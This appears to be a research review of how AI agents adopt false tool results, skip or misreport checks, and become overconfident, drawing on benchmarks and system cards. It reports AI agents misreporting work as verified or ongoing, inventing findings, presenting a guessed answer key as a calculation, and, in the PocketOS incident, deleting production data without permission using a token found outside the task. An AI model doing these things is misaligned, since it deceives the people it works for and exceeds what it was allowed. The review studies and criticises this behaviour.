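| Tool | Average adoption rate | Range across models | Average override rate | Range across models |
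|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 41.1–83.4% | 56.4% | 21.3–76.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 22.5–61.4% | 26.8% | 14.1–49.0% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 4.9–60.4% | 33.5% | 4.7–60.2% |

For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results. GPT-5.4-nano could solve 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided but adopted the tool's false output on 60% of those. Larger models generally did better, but four of the most capable ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, still had override rates of 33% to 40% on a smaller set of search questions. When six models had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation, their accuracy fell from about 98% when the tools returned correct results to 20% to 26% when both were corrupted.

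The models' final answers rarely told users that there was reason to doubt them. Only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, which included them in about half of its search answers. Yet when two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and often included the correct value.

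Yang and colleagues tried adding instructions to the prompt. The table gives the average adoption rate for six models, with accuracy on correct tool results in brackets.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
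| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Asking agents to verify did little harm to their accuracy, but they still adopted 70% of the false search results. The design limited how much verification could help, because each question had one false answer, fixed in advance, and another search would probably have returned the same one. The shop's agent would similarly gain little from running the same script twice. In both cases, the agent needs a source with different errors.

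Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found no benefit from a similar instruction. He introduced one fault into each of a series of tasks in which six models booked travel, traded shares or managed files. The models treated 91.3% of explicit error messages as problems, but only 58.8% of plausible but wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable cases where he had introduced no fault, so the 58.8% probably overstates how many wrong values they caught. In two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, prompting the agent to check each result made no difference to how often it noticed a problem.

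### Recovering without a word

Agents do much better when only one result is false. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It replaced one essential tool result in each run with a corrupted version, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. In 3,175 runs on three models, agents still reached the right answer 87.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of corruption, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

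However, in 54.8% of runs the agent recovered without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. A correct final answer in these runs could mean that the agent silently revised a false belief after reading better evidence, or that it knew the answer all along and ignored the false result.

Memory could account for many of these recoveries. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a program that writes documents on demand, and made every document false. GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the models tested could answer almost nothing from memory, scores fell nearly to zero. An agent may therefore be able to resist false evidence only on questions it can already answer from memory.

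### Which source deserves more trust?

The experiments with false tools may seem to show that agents should trust their memory more, and the experiments with ignored evidence that they should trust it less. A simple calculation gives a better standard. Suppose an agent's memory is right with probability *m* on questions of a certain kind, its tool is right with probability *t*, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, memory is right and the tool wrong with a weight of *m*(1 − *t*), while the tool is right and memory wrong with a weight of *t*(1 − *m*). Memory is the better bet only if

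*m*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *m*), which simplifies to *m* > *t*.

When memory and search conflict, the agent should side with whichever is more reliable for that kind of question. For example, if memory is 90% reliable and search is 98% reliable on 10,000 questions, and their errors are independent, search will be right and memory wrong on 980 questions, and the reverse will be true on 180. An agent that always follows search in a conflict does the best it can, even though its override rate on those 180 questions is 100%, meaning it gives up a correct answer every time.

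An override rate therefore doesn't measure how often an agent's general policy leads to errors. Yang and colleagues' override rates count only cases where the tool was wrong, and some of Zhang and Li's reversed files contradict well-known biology. An agent with a good policy could still accept wrong tool outputs in the first experiment and reject reversed data in the second. But distrust of strange data can't fully explain the second result, because agents followed the data only 67% of the time even when the reversal looked biologically ordinary.

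Whether tools or memory is more reliable also varies by model. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, instructing them to use only memory one time and only tools the other. For GPT-4o, only the tool answer was right on 7.2% of questions, and only the memory answer was right on 2.7%. For QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, the figures were 5.6% and 33.4%. The tool answers include the model's own mistakes in using the tool, so a model that uses a calculator badly may do better to trust its own arithmetic, even though the calculator is accurate. These are older models, but the same comparison would be useful for any new one.

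### Do agents track reliability?

If agents followed the rule above, they would trust a tool less when they had reason to think it unreliable, and more when their own knowledge was weak. There is some evidence for the second. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly, where memory is more likely to be out of date. But false results overrode the agents' memory more than half the time even for facts that never change.

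Agents also respond to how plausible a result is. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, adoption fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. Agents were less careful with calculations. When Yang and colleagues enlarged the calculation errors to between two and a hundred times, agents still adopted 24.5% of the false results.

Information about the source had much less effect. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to the false search results and told six models to take them into account. The models adopted the false results 71.5% of the time when the reliability score was 0.10 and 73.7% of the time when it was 0.95. They may have had no better answer to questions they couldn't answer alone, but they could have warned the user. Rousseau and colleagues made accurate documents look as if they came from known fake-news sites. Search-R1, a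 small model trained to search, answered about as many questions as before. GPT-5-mini at low effort declined to answer somewhat more often, 22.5% of the time instead of 14.0%.

The source of a result can influence agents more than its reliability does. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The two setups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool at all. For search results, the source made almost no difference.

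How directly the evidence answers the agent's question may better explain the conflicting findings. In Bronder's puzzles, where the prompt explained what each possible tool result meant, Qwen3-32B withdrew its claim every time the result contradicted it. In Soni's traps, most models that called the tool used the value it returned. Yang and colleagues' false search results also stated an answer outright. Agents did worse when they had to interpret data that conflicted with what they knew, connect a document to a long search, or notice a file they hadn't asked for. This is a conjecture, because no experiment here varies directness while keeping the question and the model the same.

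How often false evidence changes an agent's answer also depends on whether the agent has other evidence to compare it with. All of Yang and colleagues' search results for a question promoted the same false answer, while the agents in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* received one false result among accurate ones. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents used tools to answer questions about images and could compare each result with the image. Wrong tool results overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%), far less often than in web search.

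An agent may have the information to spot a false result and still not act on it. Yang and colleagues fitted linear probes to the hidden states of three models just after a tool had returned a calculation. The probes distinguished false results from correct ones almost perfectly, yet all three models often adopted the false ones. As with the probes for tool necessity, this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. When the researchers pushed the hidden states in the direction associated with false results, the models generally adopted fewer of them, but only one model became clearly more accurate. The strongest push made all three less accurate even when the tool was right.

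## How often does this happen in real work?

The experiments so far used puzzles, planted errors and questions with known answers. One of the few counts from ordinary work comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. In 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version inside the company, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't.

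In these cases, the agent ran no check, checked the wrong thing, or reported a check that never ran. Someone who reads only the tool calls can find the first fault but may miss the other two.

### What went wrong in 886 uses

Anthropic had Claude screen the transcripts using two prompts, one for issues that were unambiguously a problem and seemed fixable, and one for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then clustered the issues and published an example from each of five clusters.

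| What the model did | Cases | Cases per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5 |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3 |

In the example from the largest cluster, an engineer released a change to a live system and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude soon reported "no error signal at all", and an hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off. It had been searching the logs for one error name while 77,000 errors accumulated under different names. Once the incident was obvious, Claude estimated that the incident had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the real number was around a million. Claude also blamed the change for an alert that had fired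 about three and a half minutes before the change went live. It had repeated that claim from a subagent, another copy of Claude, without comparing the times.

Claude did check the logs in this case, which Anthropic labels "skipped cheap verification". But it searched for only one error name, and a count of zero for that name doesn't rule out errors under other names. A rule requiring the agent to query the logs before reporting would have made no difference.

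In the example from the second cluster, Claude falsely claimed to have fully verified its work. A user had asked it to rebuild a workflow that produces a revenue report. Claude ran several checks that examine a program without running it. It was also supposed to run the workflow but didn't, and it still told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end". The user ran it immediately and got an error. Claude really had done the other checks, which probably made the false claim easier to believe.

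In a third case, Claude was helping look for bugs in a system that stores customers' credentials. It opened a test session, did nothing in it, and then wrote in its findings that one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials. When the user asked for proof, Claude looked at the session and found that it contained no events.

Anthropic also describes four sessions it selected because they were close to the median in value, not because anything had gone wrong. Two of them contain similar faults. In one, Claude presented a code change as "verified by tonight's run" although it had edited the code after the run, and the user had to press Claude to run the final version. In the other, Claude confidently told an engineer that a software package lacked certain built-in search tools that it does include. Both sessions were otherwise largely successful.

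Four hand-picked sessions can't establish a rate. But if only 57 of 886 uses contained this kind of fault, a random set of four would include two or more faulty ones about 2% of the time. The screening prompts may have missed such cases or caught only the more embarrassing ones.

### Why 41 in 886 is not a prevalence rate

A screen finds some of the real cases and raises some false alarms. If it catches a share *s* of the real cases, and a share *q* of its flags are correct, the real number is

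41 × *q* / *s*.

The 41 flags are compatible with very different numbers of real cases, depending on how many cases the screen misses and how many of its flags are wrong. If 90% of the flags are correct and the screen catches half of the real cases, there are about 74 real cases, or 8.3 per 100 uses. If 90% of the flags are correct but the screen catches only a quarter of the cases, there are about 148, or 16.7 per 100. If only 60% of the flags are correct but the screen catches 90% of the cases, there are about 27, or 3.1 per 100.

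The screen probably misses many guesses that turned out to be right. In the release, revenue and credential cases, somebody found the problem with the claim by running the code, asking for proof or noticing an incident. If the revenue workflow had happened to work, the agent would have made the same false report, but the user would have been satisfied. A careful reader could still compare the report with the tool calls, but nothing in the conversation would prompt them to do so.

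The release session lasted at least 482 turns, and Claude must have made many claims in it, so the share of claims that are unsupported could be far below 4.6%. The share of users who eventually encounter one is far higher than 4.6%, because at that rate per use, a person has about even odds of encountering at least one in 15 uses.

The 886 uses also presumably include many in which no check was needed, so the count doesn't show how often the model skipped a check it should have made and can't be compared directly with the rates from controlled experiments. The users worked at the company that built the model, so they may have given it harder tasks than most customers do and may have been quicker to notice its mistakes.

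Anthropic uses these cases as evidence that the model can't yet replace its researchers, so the company had a reason to look for faults and choose striking examples. The cases are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

A different way of counting can give a much smaller number for similar behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave a seriously misleading account of how it had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored in its own traffic. In one of them, Claude calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice question, found that it wasn't among the options, and tried to guess the answer key. It then presented option J, about $3,600, as the result of the calculation and left out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch.

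If a completion is a single response, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that nearly 5% of long sessions with 500 responses contain a case. So "fewer than 0.01%" and "16 in 886" don't necessarily conflict.

### The same faults in earlier sessions

For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) draws on issues that people flagged by hand in about 5,600 sessions. It gives examples rather than counts, so readers can't tell from the two reviews whether the later Mythos 5 checks more often. Anthropic judged the failures to be similar in type and magnitude to those of previous models.

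One very long session contains all three faults. An engineer asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and keep fixing them until they passed their automated tests.

- **No check.** Claude handed the watching to subagents that quietly stopped after one round. At other times it hadn't started one.
- **A check of the wrong thing.** When Claude did look, it queried an interface that didn't report certain failures, so it described failed tests as pending.
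- **A false report.** Its status updates continued to say that it was watching.

The engineer repeatedly found the failures before Claude did. More than 2,700 turns into the session, the engineer asked whether Claude was watching, and Claude admitted that it wasn't.

In another case, checking left a researcher worse off because Claude replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and made the wrong one seem better supported. The researcher wanted to know which model had written a set of transcripts. Claude said it was Claude Haiku 4.5, then conceded that its only evidence was one line in an accompanying file. A subagent investigated, couldn't settle the question, and offered Opus 4.7 as a guess. Claude checked two side details, dropped the subagent's caveat, and reported Opus 4.7, saying "I verified this myself". A colleague later confirmed that the answer was Haiku 4.5.

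The table gives three further cases from the two reviews:

| Task | What Claude did | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Show the selected dictation language in an app | It left out one screen because it assumed that the screen had no language setting. The screen had one. | No check |
| Run a scan to test whether the billing figures are right | It reported that the scan had finished and never looked at the billing figures. | Check of the wrong thing |
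| Improve a website's design | It built its own screenshot tool, which could have interrupted the user's video call, although its saved notes described a method that worked. | No check |

### Have newer models improved?

Newer models do much better on Anthropic's short tests of diligence. In one, the model summarizes a transcript of coding work that partly failed. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, left out important failures 27.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8. In another, the model answers questions about programs in which a function silently changes a value. Opus 4.7 answered 25% of the questions wrong because it didn't trace the code far enough, and Opus 4.8 got none wrong. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the first test and missed one question on the second.

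The next test measures only false reports. The prompt asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. It fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that it ran a tool. A companion test refers to something that isn't there, such as a file the user forgot to attach, and the model fails if it invents the contents. Anthropic wrote 500 prompts for each test. The table shows the failure rates.

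| Model | Invented a tool's output | Invented missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

Mythos 5 came out two weeks after Opus 4.8 and is more capable, but it invented tool output more than twice as often. Anthropic links this to the model's greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped it get more factual questions right. The rates in the first column are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Anthropic built that test from prompts that an older model, Opus 4.6, had failed.

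Opus 5 got perfect or nearly perfect scores on three tests of diligence, but people who tried it before its release still had complaints. Anthropic lists overconfident and unsupported claims as a theme of the feedback from its staff. Some of these claims relied on data the model had made up, and "theatrical retractions" often followed. Staff also complained that the model kept rechecking answers it had already verified, so it apparently checks both too little and too much. Users outside the company reported that it sometimes investigated less than they had asked.

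Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of this assessment with the company's internal records. Mythos 5 concluded that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. It also noted that the draft omitted Opus 5's tendency to pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, as Mythos 5 itself had done in the release case. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable, revised the draft, and plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

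The tests and the complaints can both be accurate. The tests are short and use small programs, and Anthropic warns that they are worse at predicting behavior in long sessions, where these faults are most likely. In the session with the code changes, Claude lost track of its own watchers over thousands of turns, which no short test could reproduce.

In one of the tests that Opus 5 passed, the agent has to find out why a computing job is failing and decide whether to take a server out of service. Anthropic included only cases in which the agent should leave the server alone, so an agent that never acted would get a perfect score without investigating. The company notes that Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on this test because it was more hesitant to act, not more thorough.

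In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task. This was in an automated audit, not everyday work. In the same audit, the model accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. All the evidence here comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. There is reasonable evidence that false reports have become rarer, though not steadily from one model to the next, and much less evidence about whether agents make more of the checks they need.

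### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The most thoroughly described accident of this kind happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, dates it to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where programmers try out changes before releasing them.

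1. The agent found that a set of credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It used the token to send a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds.

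The volume held the live data of PocketOS's customers. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The agent acted as if the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It could have looked up some of what it needed to know. Eleven days earlier, a user had asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong volume with the same type of request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied by quoting the company's documentation, which states that the request "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". According to Crane, the documentation also states that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

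Neither sentence would have told the agent which environment this volume belonged to. For that, it would have had to inspect the volume's connections or ask Crane. But reading that the deletion was permanent should have made it stop and check. More than 30 hours later, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Even if those 30 hours had been the only loss, skipping a one-minute check that settled the question would have made sense only if the agent was more than 99.94% sure the deletion was safe.

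The token's permissions made the mistake possible. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. With a token limited to staging, the request would presumably have failed. Crane wanted tokens limited by task, so that one created for managing domains could do nothing else.

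Railway also gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to software requests.

Railway eventually recovered the deleted data, according to an April 27 post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware (2026). Crane had thought that the most recent backup he could recover was three months old, because Railway kept the newer ones in the deleted volume, and he had restored his service from that backup. But Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Neither Crane nor, as far as anyone can tell, the agent knew at the time that the deletion could be reversed.

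Besides skipping the check, the agent deleted the volume without permission, using a token that its owner had created for something else. Correctly identifying the volume would have saved the customers' data, but the deletion would have been unacceptable even if the volume had belonged to staging alone.

The incident shows that a skipped check can do serious damage, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. People report deletions that destroy something, but not the ones where an agent correctly guessed that a volume was disposable, and there is no count of how many volumes agents delete in total.

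### What an apology is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, hadn't read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as the agent's own testimony about what went wrong.

The confession isn't evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote it afterwards, when asked about the deletion, and could draw on both its rules and what it had done. An agent that never considered which environment the volume belonged to could have written the same confession as one that considered the question and dismissed it.

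Anyone with the full trajectory could check the confession's claims about actions, such as not reading the documentation, against the agent's tool calls. The tool calls can't confirm that the agent "guessed", because that is a claim about its reasons. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence of those reasons than the confession, though written reasoning can also omit what actually led to a decision.

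Models sometimes misdescribe how they reached an answer. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes for Opus 5 and found cases in which the model claimed reasoning or validation steps that its reasoning didn't contain. In one case, a visual puzzle about folding a cube, the model chose option B in its private reasoning because B was the typical answer to such puzzles, but it told the user that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent at the edges. If a model can give a false account of what it did moments earlier, its later account of a deletion doesn't deserve much trust either.

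The same caution applies to the sessions at Anthropic, in which Claude often explained its own mistakes fluently. The evidence for those mistakes is the errors in the logs, the time of the alert and the empty test session, none of which depends on Claude's apologies. An apology also doesn't show that the agent will do better next time. After its second correction in the session with the code changes, Claude saved a rule for itself about how to watch the changes properly, and then broke the rule several times.

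## Why do models act on what they already believe?

The agent at the online shop might delete `orders_test` without running the settings query for at least three reasons. It may be wrongly sure that the name is accurate. It may have some internal sign that it should check, but one that doesn't affect what it does, as in the knowing-doing gap. Or it may recognize that it should check and skip the query to save effort. The tool calls are identical in all three cases, but a better sense of its own limits would help the agent only in the first.

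The way developers train, grade and deploy models could produce any of these faults. Researchers have the most direct evidence about misplaced confidence.

### How to measure overconfidence

An agent is well calibrated if the claims it holds at 90% are right nine times in ten. To test this, researchers usually ask the model how confident it is in each answer, group the answers by stated confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 claims about databases:

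| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 10 points |
| 99% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 9 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims:

0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.6 points, or 0.086.

A perfectly calibrated agent would score 0. The last row matters most for skipped checks. The agent thinks it has a 1% chance of being wrong about those claims when the chance is actually 10%, so it undervalues checking them by a factor of ten.

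An agent can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help it choose which claims to check. If it said "80%" about all 100 claims, for example, its ECE would be 0, because 80 of them are correct. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the agent that always says "80%" and 0.67 for the one in the table.

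The Brier score covers both faults. It is the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The two agents score 0.160 and 0.158. The agent in the table ranks its claims better, but its overconfidence cancels nearly all of that advantage.

All of these measures rely on the model's self-reports, which may differ from what drives its behavior. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B reported never needing a tool but still called one on some questions.

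### Searching can make a wrong answer feel certain

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that whether tools improve an agent's calibration depends on the tool. They tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with no tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

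The table gives the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. It includes only questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, so a different mix of questions can't explain the changes.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, factual questions (NQ) | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Search, multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
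| Code, competition math (AIME 2024) | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Code, competition math (AIME 2025) | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Code, mixed math (MATH-500) | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often crashes or returns an error, which is a sign that something is wrong. A search engine returns results whether or not they answer the question, and the results look relevant because they tend to share words with it. Xuan and colleagues also suggest that the agent treats searching itself as "due diligence".

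The study didn't test this explanation separately, and it used the two tools on different kinds of questions, so the subject matter might account for some of the difference. A search engine that reports when it has no good match could test the explanation. If the feedback matters, the model's confidence should fall after such a report. The model was also overconfident in the code results, where it was still 87% to 89% sure of answers that were all wrong.

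The model was already about 87% sure of its wrong factual answers before it had any tool, and it was even more sure after a search that didn't help. If agents act on their stated confidence, this might help explain why they skip a first search, or don't search again after an unhelpful one.

### Training a model to report doubt

Xuan and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence through training. The agent had to state its confidence, *q*, with each answer, and the reward depended on both. One version of the reward was

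*R* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²,

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This has a loophole. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a right answer with zero confidence, so the agent can play safe by giving wrong answers and disowning them. The 3-billion-weight model's ECE on NQ fell from 0.528 to 0.091 under this reward, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

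Their preferred reward separates right answers from wrong ones:

- A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²), which is never less than 1.
- A wrong answer earns −β₂*q*², which is never more than 0.

The positive numbers β₁ and β₂ set how strongly confidence affects the reward. The next table compares this reward with the usual one, which ignores confidence, on 1,000 factual questions not used in training.

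| Model | Accuracy, usual → new | ECE, usual → new | AUROC, usual → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

The AUROC rose for all three models. Lowering every confidence by the same factor would have left it unchanged, so the models didn't just learn to report lower numbers. The new reward also improved calibration when the agents used a live web search and when a model used code for math, although that model's ECE on the AIME problems stayed above 0.5. A reward that penalized searching, which Xuan and colleagues tested for comparison, hardly changed the ECE on these questions.

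Ordinary training leaves small search agents more overconfident than they need to be. It is less clear whether this overconfidence makes them skip checks. Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence, but they didn't measure whether the better-calibrated agents searched more when they were unsure. If those agents didn't search more, overconfidence was not the reason for the skipped checks.

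### Guessing without tools

Large models also give answers they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and they have to answer from memory or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

This rate is how often the model gave a wrong answer on the questions it didn't get right. At maximum effort, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

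A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is overconfident. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions, gets 81 right and 9 wrong, and declines the other 10. Its rate is 47% (9 wrong answers out of the 19 questions it didn't get right), but it is perfectly calibrated if it was 90% sure of each answer. A second model answers only 40 questions, gets 38 right and 2 wrong, and declines 60. Its rate is 3% (2 out of 62), although it is far less useful.

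The benchmark's leader, Claude Fable 5.2, is in a similar position to the first model. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion weights, had one of the lowest such rates at 8%, which is possible because declining to answer takes little knowledge.

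The models had no way to check their answers, so none of these guesses is a skipped check. The test measures how readily a model answers when the only alternative is to admit that it doesn't know. An agent with a search tool can also look for the answer. A model that guesses freely in this test might search first whenever it can, and a model that declines might do so without searching. One could test this by asking the same questions with a search tool available. If the models with high rates didn't search any less than the others, readiness to guess would be an unlikely cause of skipped checks.

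### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have taught models to guess. It first shows that a model will have some false beliefs even if its training text contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

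A model could still decline to state a prior that may be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading rewards guessing instead. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Even guessing a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring.

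They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and telling the model so. A guess then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of 9, for example, a guess is worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

The same arithmetic gives the value of a check. Suppose the model is 95% sure of an answer and could look it up, which would always earn 1 point.

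| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at once | Value of looking it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, looking up an answer still earns more than guessing if the check is free. But the check is worth only a tenth of what it would be worth with a 9-point penalty for wrong answers, so a small disadvantage to checking is enough to make skipping it the better choice. The scoring also rewards guessing when a search turns up nothing conclusive, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

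The argument that grading is to blame rests on a theorem and a survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules. Grading can't be the whole explanation, because developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. Some leaderboards have also changed. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now includes AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. But even with a one-point penalty, a model can expect a better score from answering than from abstaining whenever it is more than 50% sure.

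### Rewards that ignore the number of calls

Developers often train agents with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) blames this kind of reward for agents that check too much. If the reward doesn't penalize tool calls, any increase in the chance of a right answer justifies a call, even an increase of one in ten thousand.

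As Qwen2.5-7B was trained to solve math problems with a code tool, its average number of tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Training then continued with a reward that subtracted 0.05 from the score for a right answer for each call. Across three sets of math problems, the average fell from 5.1 calls with the old reward to 1.7 with the new one, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A larger model went from 2.8 calls to 1.1 with no loss of average accuracy.

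This is good evidence that the reward affects the number of calls. But it doesn't explain calls that make the answer worse, which a reward for right answers should discourage. Zeng and colleagues found many such calls when they gave models a code tool for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They divided each model's problems into those it solved at least half the time without tools and those it didn't:

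| Model | Easy problems, without → with tool | Calls per easy problem | Hard problems, without → with tool | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0% → 20.1% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% → 97.6% | 0.56 | 8.1% → 10.3% | 0.92 |

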